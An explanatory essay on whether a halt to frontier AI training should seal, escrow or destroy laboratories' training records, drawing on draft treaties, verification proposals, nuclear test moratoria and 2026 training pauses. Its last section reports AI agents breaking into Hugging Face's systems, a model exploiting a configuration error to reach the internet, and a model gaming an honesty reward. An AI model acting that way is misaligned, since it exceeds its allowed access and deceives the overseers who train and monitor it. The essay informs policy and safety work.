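# Sealing, escrowing or destroying frontier AI training records under a pause agreement

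## What a training record contains and what a halt could do with it

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, by running one very large computation on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to halt AI training above a stated size, either for a fixed time or until the parties meet stated conditions. Such a halt would stop the computation but leave in place the files in which each laboratory recorded how to carry it out. These instructions for operators, reports on failed runs, settings, data recipes, experiment logs and code together make up the training record.

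Anyone trying to break the halt would want the training record immediately, and so would a laboratory with permission to resume. An agreement could require laboratories to seal the record, deposit it with a third party or destroy it. If the agreement doesn't address the record, every laboratory keeps its files accessible.

### What a laboratory writes down

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts text well. During a run, engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall over time. The system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the run's internal state from which training can resume.

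Training code spreads the model over the chips, feeds in text, computes each adjustment and writes the checkpoints. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, Meta's engineers wasted some early runs of OPT-175B because they had not yet found a bug in the code that splits the model's arithmetic among several chips. Code that has been through a full-size run is worth more than its length suggests, because its developers have already done the work of finding faults of this kind.

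A configuration file specifies the settings of one training run, such as how many layers the model has, how much text it takes in per step, and how large each adjustment is (the learning rate). Engineers can try many combinations on a small model. The OPT team had no time for a wide search at full size, and settings that had worked on smaller models did not always work at that size, so it mostly followed settings that other teams had published. A frontier laboratory has few others to copy from, so its own old configuration files are the natural starting point.

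The data-mixture recipe lists the sources of text, their proportions and the cleaning steps. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT*, the paper on Meta's model, that they dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection. Some parts had raised the risk of instability in trials on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and others seemed unsuitable for different reasons. The finished dataset alone would not show what the team had tried and rejected.

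Experiment logs record the settings of every run, the version of the code and data, the loss at each step and the speed of the machines. Tracking systems often store checkpoints and final weights with these entries. If an agreement treated weights and records differently, someone would first have to separate them, which would make it harder to carry out.

Operators can also use logs to calculate how often to save checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses training on 504 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most laboratories train). Over 1,294 hours the operators counted 23 abnormal terminations, so the mean time between failures, M, was about 56 hours. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2δM), where δ is the time that one save takes. If a save took two minutes, the best interval would be about 1.9 hours. The formula is public,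 but an operator without the log would have to guess M or wait for the machines to fail again.

A runbook pairs each alarm with a response, such as checking whether the data supply has stalled when the chips sit below half their capacity for ten minutes. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, is a similar public document that lists dos and don'ts from real runs on the laboratory's supercomputers.

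A postmortem is the report engineers write after something goes wrong, giving the remedy and, if they found it, the cause. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, lists 41 incidents. In one, a cloud service began refusing requests because the team's software recycled all its sessions at once. Calls to stop a session reached about 117 a second against a limit of 30, partly because the software tried to stop the same session 8 to 13 times. The team responded by building its own service. Other entries leave the cause open, and only ten of the 41 record any bound on the computing time at stake. Real postmortems are patchy, so a successor who inherited them would still have plenty to work out.

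### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta published a large example of such notes in May 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that its engineers had built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The engineers on call wrote the 114-page logbook while they kept the training run going on 992 GPUs. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and estimates that the machines did useful work for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. The model is small and old by present standards, but the form of the notes is still instructive.

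Hardware failures take up much of the logbook. Typical entries read "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68" (a node is one machine in the cluster). For each one, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machine, took it out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines cycled out over two months, and from this they infer about 70 more restarts that were automatic. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

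Loss spikes, which *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines as sudden rises in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery over a certain period, caused more trouble. Meta's engineers found that they could rescue the run by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. They had noticed that the loss tended to diverge when a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from vanishing fell to zero and the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply. So they looked for a checkpoint at which the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals would shrink. Early in training they also lowered the cap on the size of each adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, but it didn't help and they switched back.

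The team kept the logbook because its five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months and little room for error. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, took unofficial notes at a talk by Susan Zhang, who worked on the run. He reports that the training itself needed about 33 days and that the team spent the first month of the project on some ten false starts. At the same workshop, a Google engineer described a different remedy for loss spikes from the one in the logbook. Her team had traced the spikes to particular batches of text, so it restarted training just before the batch and skipped it.

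Meta published all this partly to disclose how much human labour an unstable run demands and partly to help others build on the work, as Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains. In both cases Meta assumed that a written record helps the next team, and a halt agreement would have to address the record for the same reason.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, automation handled nearly every interruption, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the period covered. Much of what engineers did by hand and recorded in prose in 2021 has probably since moved into code. If so, an agreement that locked up the notebooks but left the training code on the servers would miss a good part of the record's value.

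### What lies outside the record

A training run produces weights, and the record describes how to produce them again. A party that holds the weights can use the model without the record. Nearly every proposal for a halt begins with the chips used for training, because they are large, costly and hard to hide.

An agreement cannot seal papers and logbooks that have already been published, because thousands of people have downloaded them. *Resources* (2024) lists such logbooks, including those of Meta and of BigScience, an open research project that trained the model BLOOM. An agreement can still cover whatever is in the leading laboratories' private files but not in the public literature.

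Documents do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice. According to Teague's notes on Zhang's account, the OPT team had no formal process for its experiments and settled most questions by debate. The logbook records the decisions, but another team with a slightly different training curve would have to debate them again, and the best settings differed between one generation of Nvidia chips and the next. Few people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development. They would keep their skill whether the records were sealed, escrowed or destroyed, although it may fade during a long halt.

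A ban on training alone would leave the training record intact. Inspectors who monitor chips can tell whether a large run is under way, but a stored file draws no unusual power and breaks no limit on computation. The companies would also survive, with their storage, engineers and old runbooks in place. Scher, working from a draft agreement built on chip controls and research restrictions, supposes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could continue serving their existing models. Some of the files in the record would then be in daily use, because the code that runs a model overlaps with the code that trains it. An agreement meant to put the record out of reach must require that explicitly and specify which of a working company's files it covers.

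### Sealing, escrow and destruction

Sealing, escrow and destruction differ in who holds the record, who can access it and whether the parties can reverse the decision. Sealing and escrow both depend on a release rule, which specifies the condition for opening the record and the parties who must consent.

| Option | Who holds the record | Who can open it | Can the parties undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
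| Sealing | The laboratory that made it | Lawfully, only those whom the release rule names; in practice, the laboratory at any time | Yes, at once |
| Escrow | A third party | The custodian, once the parties in the release rule consent | Yes, while the custodian keeps an intact copy |
| Destruction | Nobody, if no copy survives | Nobody | No |

A seal, which may be a physical tag on a vault or a cryptographic one on an encrypted archive, lets inspectors tell when somebody has opened the vault or archive but doesn't stop anyone from opening it. Escrow makes the records harder to access, but it requires trusting the custodian to guard the files against theft, keep them readable and refuse a powerful member state that asks for them early. Destroying the records avoids the need for a custodian.

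All three share the completeness problem. Inspectors can confirm what a laboratory handed over or erased, but not that no other copy exists. This problem is worse for digital files than for most objects of arms control, because files are easy to copy and copying leaves the original unchanged. Scher makes a related point about algorithmic secrets, which are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

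### Breakout and the three tests

Breakout time is the time between a party's decision to violate or leave the agreement and its completion of a prohibited model. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it measures how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. In a covert breakout, a party conceals its violation and usually trains on chips it never declared. In an open breakout, it openly withdraws or starts training, usually on chips it already has.

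A state planning a covert breakout can copy its training record before inspectors arrive, and sealing, escrowing or destroying the original would then come too late. A seal is nearly useless against an open breakout, because the violator no longer cares who knows. Escrow abroad or destruction could delay an open violator if it had kept no copy.

Three tests apply to each option. The first is the effect on breakout time, meaning how much longer a violator, covert or open, would need than if its files had stayed on its servers. The second is verifiability, meaning how far the other parties can check that a laboratory did what it promised. The third is the value for a restart, the authorised resumption of frontier training once the conditions of the halt are met. Without the record, laboratories would repeat old failures at full cost, including dangerous runs if the record had notes on them.

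Scher proposes that inspectors review training on monitored chips to make sure it uses no new methods relevant to frontier AI, and that high-risk organisations keep auditable records of their work. An inspector needs to know the old methods to recognise a new one. Destroying training records would remove part of the baseline for that comparison, while a sealed or escrowed record could serve as a baseline if the release rule allowed inspectors to consult it.

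The tests conflict in the case of Meta's OPT project. Suppose a halt had begun in January 2022, just after the run ended, with the logbook still private. The logbook would most obviously have helped a second team by letting it skip a month of false starts. Destroying it would take that month's head start away from a violator, but also from Meta once it had permission to resume. Sealing it in Meta's offices would preserve the head start for both, although a violator would reveal itself by opening the seal. Escrow would preserve it for the lawful user alone, as long as the custodian held the only copy. But the logbook's 114 pages fit into a single email attachment, and no inspector could rule out that an engineer had sent a copy home. If a copy had leaked that way, destruction would slow down only the team that had complied.

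## What draft agreements to halt AI say about existing records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft agreement for a halt, but none of its fifteen articles requires a laboratory to keep, seal, deposit or destroy the files from its earlier training runs. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Several clauses come close to a rule on existing files and would affect what anyone could later do with them.

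Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and the Coalition Technical Body would handle monitoring.

### Training and chips

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), about a third of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Before such a run begins, the state reports all the training code and data to the Technical Body, which can request any further documents. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing.

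The inspectors read sensitive material under supervision, the facility logs their access, and they cannot remove data or storage devices. An agreement could use the same arrangement for a sealed training record. But as written, the clause applies only to new runs. The most valuable files in a laboratory's record describe frontier runs finished before the halt. Those runs were above the limit, so nobody would submit them for approval. Inspectors would see old code only if a laboratory reused it in a smaller, permitted run.

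The protection against leaks also has a gap, because Article X obliges the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. That includes any copies of the model, which Article IV lets the Technical Body request during and after training. If a laboratory deposited its runbooks with the Technical Body, both governments would get those too, so the Technical Body couldn't act as an escrow custodian unless the drafters changed Article X.

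Articles V and VI deal with chips. States have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. They must also submit a register of the chips, including any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories and lets the Executive Council cap their yearly output, so that no state can stockpile chips for a breakout.

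Article V contains the draft's only procedure for destroying anything in normal times. Owners cannot scrap chips on their own. Even a broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body has arranged to certify its destruction, and the certificate is kept on file. But an owner could delete all its training logs, or copy them to another country, without telling anyone. Extending the certificates to files would not solve the completeness problem, because a certificate would show only that one copy had been destroyed.

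Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips. They accept that this would lengthen breakout time, since a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they doubt that the extra time justifies destroying them. This reasoning doesn't apply to training records because inspectors cannot track files, which weakens the case for leaving the records where they are. Destroying files, however, delays a violator less than destroying chips, because a violator with a hidden copy has nothing to rebuild.

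If the chips were still in place, computing time alone would hardly slow someone who openly violated the agreement. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in just under three hours. A frontier model takes far more computation than that, but much of the delay would still come from preparing the run and recovering from its failures, and a training record helps with both.

Article VII has operators declare what their chips are doing and lets the Technical Body rerun a declared job to check the declaration. A rerun needs the original code, data and settings, so operators would have to keep these from the first day of the halt for as long as a check was possible, although the draft sets no retention period.

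### Research, inspections and withdrawal

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train it outside monitored facilities, or lead to better AI chips. A Research Controls division within the Technical Body classifies this research as controlled or banned, and monitors the controlled research. States must not publish, teach, host or otherwise share banned research.

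It isn't clear that an old runbook would count as banned research, because the article targets improvements and a runbook describes a method that already exists. Even if the division decided that the notes were banned research, a laboratory that kept them to itself wouldn't be sharing them, but it might break the rule by handing them to an escrow custodian. The division can clarify its categories, so it could exempt such deposits, but a state might hesitate to rely on it doing so.

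Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company had produced it. Because the Act covered all data on the subject, an AI agreement that followed it more closely would cover old runbooks as well as new research.

Under Article IX, each state would build secure infrastructure for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, meaning restricted findings that researchers make by accident. The suggested models include the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data and government instructions for dealing with spills of classified information. This is the closest the draft comes to providing secure storage for dangerous AI knowledge. It would cover only new discoveries, though a state could presumably store old records there too. The article also allows American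 and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations that used to do AI research, but it includes no instructions about the old records kept there.

Article X sets up challenge inspections, in which a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until the inspectors enter, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches can find chips being removed, but not files sent over a network. The Executive Council must also agree to each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on its own territory.

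The same article protects whistleblowers and cancels any contract that would silence them. But an engineer who knew of a hidden copy of a runbook would have no violation to report, because the draft doesn't forbid keeping it. Almost any explicit rule on records would fix this. If an agreement ordered laboratories to seal, deposit or destroy their records, a hidden copy would be evidence of a breach.

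A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that time, it must help the others certify that it will be unable to train dangerous AI. It must either place its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" outside its territory, under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft never defines "ASI-enabling assets", and its only example is equipment for making advanced chips.

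The article's purpose suggests that "ASI-enabling assets" should include training records, because a state that had left the agreement could buy new chips and use its old runbooks to resume faster. But the wording fits machines better, since files don't operate. The term also appears in Article XII, which allows sabotage and even military strikes against a state that is building superintelligence. These actions must stop once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chip clusters or its ASI-enabling assets, so the state would need to know whether those assets include its training records.

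Scher and colleagues mention tougher arrangements for withdrawal that they left out of their draft agreement. For example, states could put key infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Doing the same with training records would amount to holding them in escrow abroad.

### Why inspectors would need the old records

Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, uses it as the starting point for his catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous know-how from spreading. He ranks the methods within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Four of the 28 methods directly concern training records.

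The tenth of the twelve methods for declared organisations is recordkeeping on request. An organisation would keep its meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and give inspectors any they asked for. Inspectors could compare these with what they can observe themselves, such as product releases. Scher also suggests a signed ledger of the organisation's code. The organisation could build this by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. He thinks organisations would accept recordkeeping more readily than resident auditors, but that it gives weaker evidence. It would also provide little evidence about the years before the duty began.

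The first method in the same group is AI-assisted code review, in which an AI system would read the organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only whether they complied, so that human inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the system, and to rule out sabotage by the system itself. A similar tool could perhaps compare a new training run with a sealed archive and report the result without any person reading the archive.

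The best-ranked verification method for declared chips is Scher's proposed review of training code for novel methods. Many experiments on algorithms need few chips, so a violator could run them on a small hidden cluster. To train a large model with the results, the violator would want one of the big clusters that inspectors monitor, where the review is meant to catch the new methods. The review would miss a project that did both its research and its training in secret data centres, but Scher still counts it among the especially valuable verification methods.

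Published papers would give inspectors part of the baseline for this check, and the rest is in the laboratories' private files. Suppose that three years into a halt, a laboratory submits a permitted run that uses an unpublished technique for preventing loss spikes. Its engineers have done nothing wrong if they devised the technique before the halt, but if they devised it last month, they have probably done banned research. Inspectors with access to the laboratory's old records could check whether the technique was already there. If the agreement had made the laboratory erase those records, the engineers could claim that the technique was old and the proof was gone, and inspectors could not tell from that answer whether the laboratory had cheated.

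I think this is a serious argument against destruction, but the MIRI draft partly gets around it.

Under the draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. Inspectors can therefore refuse an unlisted technique without an archive showing when it was invented. But refusing a run doesn't show whether anyone has done banned research, and Scher and colleagues want the review to produce evidence of that as well. The whitelist's contents are also a problem, because listing only published techniques would stop laboratories from using private methods they developed lawfully, while listing the private methods too would reveal them to everyone who reads it.

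A laboratory could deposit a fingerprint of each file before the halt and later produce the file to prove that it hadn't changed. This works if the laboratory seals the file or places it in escrow, but not if it destroys the file, because nothing would be left to compare with the fingerprint.

Using the record as a baseline would also give laboratories a reason to hand in all of it. If a laboratory left out a method and later used it in a monitored run, the method would look like the product of banned research. This helps with only part of the completeness problem, since a laboratory could hand in everything and still keep a secret copy, and it has no effect on a laboratory that never plans to train on monitored chips. Some laboratories might also pad their archives with half-tested ideas so that they could later claim that those ideas predated the pause. Inspectors could ask for the experiment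 logs behind each idea, which are harder to invent in bulk.

The last of the four methods, the non-proliferation of algorithms and data, is the closest to sealing or escrow. AI organisations would secure the methods and data they hold today, leaving outsiders with only what the open-source community knows, which Scher estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He expects this to delay forbidden projects at first, but not to give lasting assurance that they have not advanced.

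His caveat that algorithmic secrets are small and hard to secure applies to some parts of a training record more than others. An engineer can remember that lowering the cap on adjustments steadied a run and pass this on in a sentence, but hardly anyone could reproduce from memory the code that coordinates thousands of chips. Locking up the record would therefore protect the code much better than the short lessons, some of which may have cost just as much to learn.

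The catalogue's section on covert projects, which begins with whistleblowers, is probably more useful for finding hidden copies. Scher points to a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might lead an engineer to report a colleague who took an archive home, a copy that an inspector could not discover by examining the sealed original.

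### How the length and end of a halt change the case

The value of keeping a record depends on whether, and when, anyone expects to use it again. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines what conditions should allow states to relax a cap on training computation. Finke calls these relaxation conditions and imagines the cap rising in steps as states meet each one. The earlier treaties in the survey include nuclear, biological and environmental agreements. None of them lists criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

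Finke rates several kinds of condition for ending an agreement by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how much precedent they have. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether AI has become safer to develop. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a more accurate guide but harder to verify. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

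The MIRI draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

After a five-year halt, many of the engineers would still be available and would remember a good deal. Destroying the record would delay a lawful restart somewhat and give laboratories a strong motive to hide copies, because they could expect to need them soon. Finke warns that developers confident of the expiry date could spend the time before it preparing to train. With open access to their records, they could revise their runbooks and rehearse their code. Sealing the records until the parties agreed on the conditions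 would make that harder.

In a halt of several decades, the engineers would retire or forget, and the record would become the main surviving account of how to train a frontier model. It might be out of date by then if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Ten years of progress at that rate would cut it by a factor of nearly 60,000, leaving little reason to use the old method.

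But the draft bans both the research behind this progress and the design of better AI chips. If the bans worked, replacement chips would resemble the old ones, and the old settings would still work on them. After twenty years the record might still be the best training recipe available. That would make it more valuable both to a laboratory with permission to restart and to a violator, so a long halt isn't by itself a reason to destroy the record.

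Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Finke's figure is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so that much notice should let the signatories stay ahead. Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up.

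Finke's plan requires a departing state to resume work quickly, so the state should get its training records back within four months. If it had destroyed them, or if an escrow custodian took a year to release them, it might lose its lead anyway. The MIRI draft aims instead to leave a departing state unable to train dangerous AI, so by its logic the state would never get its records back. Negotiators would have to decide what withdrawal is for before writing a rule on records.

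### Other drafts and the state of talks

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit as the MIRI draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, but would have states prohibit the possession, transfer and use of AI systems above it as well as their development. Laboratories would have to give up models that the MIRI draft lets them keep running. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

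Miotti's main articles have no rule on training records either. The gap matters more here because, once a laboratory had given up the weights, the record would be the quickest way to produce them again. A lawyer might argue that the ban on possession already covers the record, because the treaty's definition of AI includes sets of techniques. The argument looks weak, since the ban applies to systems that took a certain amount of computation to develop, and a training record is not such a system.

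The treaty would also create an international agency to study how to control very powerful AI. The cap could be lifted once the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level and superintelligent AI. Without the old training records, the agency would have to rediscover how to train such models.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the MIRI draft, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It replaces the two-member council with a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority. Its article on training has no whitelist. It requires protections against copying or unauthorised disclosure of data, but lacks the MIRI draft's explicit ban on inspectors removing data. However, its agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, which makes it a more plausible escrow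 custodian than a body that must pass everything to the US and Chinese governments.

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote all these drafts. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In July 2026 Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as still at a very early stage. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but they were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

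MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft from May 2026, describes how states might reach binding limits in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint promises and limited exchanges of information. They would then disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. In the full draft, the early disclosures cover the purpose, hardware and location of AI systems but leave out weights and algorithms. Laboratories could therefore have years of warning before anyone asked what was in their training records, and plenty of time to copy them. At the first stage, they could deposit fingerprints of their archives without revealing the contents. The fingerprints could later show whether an archive had changed since before the halt began, but they wouldn't prevent copying.

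## Halts that kept the means to restart: nuclear testing and the 2026 training pauses

No treaty has yet halted AI training, so the nearest evidence on how fast a stopped programme can restart comes from halts in nuclear testing and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's self-imposed training pauses in 2026. In each case, the party that stopped kept its records and at least some of its experienced staff.

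### Two days' notice in 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as they opened talks in Geneva on a test ban. They had no signed agreement and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty over the next two months or so. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalls in his *Memoirs* that Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet scientists of the decision at a meeting on 10 July, 53 days before the first explosion. On 30 October, 112 days after the meeting, they exploded the largest bomb in history. It helped that engineers on an older project had already modified an aircraft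 in the mid-1950s to carry a bomb of that size.

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests needed ships, aircraft and a Pacific site, and the new American series began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Preparation alone would have taken less time, since Kennedy had hesitated and also needed British consent to use Christmas Island.

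American weapons work hadn't stopped completely during the moratorium. In *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt describe 35 experiments that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out in 1960 and 1961. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and the government didn't count them as weapons tests. The experiments resolved questions about warhead safety and also gave the staff work to do.

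Kennedy said in a televised address on 2 March 1962 that he had considered another moratorium with American preparations kept in constant readiness, and had rejected it as "impossible of execution". He argued that leading scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay on standby until another country broke the agreement.

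The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. In return for their support, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for four safeguards, which Kennedy accepted before the Senate voted:

- an active programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly
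- better means of detecting violations

The safeguards solved Kennedy's staffing problem by letting weapons designers continue their work. They helped win over people who feared another Soviet surprise, but the United States went on to explode hundreds more bombs underground. An AI agreement that permitted large training runs to keep research teams in practice would have the same weakness.

### Test readiness since 1992

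The United States held its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. He signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the halt has depended on policy. Clinton also attached safeguards, one of which was to keep the basic capability to resume testing.

Test readiness is the time from a president's order to an explosion. It depends on having a device, a shaft or tunnel, instruments that can send readings before the blast destroys them, safety approvals and an experienced crew.

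The laboratories tried to save what the last test crews knew. They scanned and catalogued old test reports, and Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, videotaped long interviews with retired staff. At Lawrence Livermore, the physicist Greg Spriggs led a team that tracked down films of the atmospheric tests, some of which were already decomposing. By 2017 the team had scanned about 4,200 of an estimated 10,000 films. It remeasured the fireballs with modern software and found that some of the old figures were wrong by 20 or 30 per cent. If the government had locked the films away in 1992, they would have kept decaying and the errors would have stayed in the record.

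The laboratories also use the old test data routinely. Without new explosions, they rely partly on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work, and they check their simulation codes against past tests.

By the mid-1990s, US policy was to be able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months. In 2002 a panel set up by Congress and chaired by John Foster, a former director of Livermore, recommended shortening this to between three months and a year, depending on the test. In September 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general warned that the department might miss even the existing 24-to-36-month target, partly because experienced people were leaving. In 2003 Congress chose 18 months and set a deadline of October 2006 for reaching it, although some members who controlled the budget preferred to fund a longer preparation time.

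In its November 2017 stockpile plan, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, estimated that a simple test would take 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of its usual rules. A fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability about 60 months. A government could therefore test much sooner if it only wanted to make a political point than if it wanted to learn something from the test. Breakout time for AI also depends on the goal, since resuming an interrupted run is quicker than preparing a new generation of model.

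In 1961 the United States needed ten days to go from an order to an underground nuclear test. Forty years later it planned on needing two or three years, even though its test data was largely intact. Good archives evidently don't keep readiness times short when crews disperse, equipment ages and safety rules tighten. An AI halt might erode a laboratory's readiness less, because data centres that still served existing models would keep many of the same machines and engineers at work.

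### Talk of testing again

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would involve parts of a weapon but no nuclear explosion. On 5 November President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for testing, after his defence minister recommended starting preparations at once on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret explosive test in June 2020, which China denied.

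In 2023 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, pointed to satellite images of new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. The United States uses the tunnels at its site for experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, but in such images, maintaining readiness to test looks much like preparing to test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

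The training pauses of 2026 were much narrower than a treaty halt. Each company chose for itself what to stop and when to resume.

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
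| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI, from September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks planned |

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume.

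OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued during the pause (Fortune, 2026), so the engineers never had to rebuild an idle organisation. OpenAI still described "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, so the research that resumed was also more expensive.

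OpenAI paused training a second time after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and got limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found unknown software flaws that engineers then had to fix. Much of the pause therefore went on repairs, and a laboratory that skipped them, as a violator might, could presumably have restarted sooner.

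Anthropic recovered even faster in February. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and piling up caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training. The checkpoint is not part of the training record, but to choose the right one, the engineers had to know when the behaviour had started.

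Anthropic used the April freeze to rebuild the software behind its training tasks. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks in use for faults ranging from broken instructions to rewards a model could win by cheating, and readmitted them only after repair.

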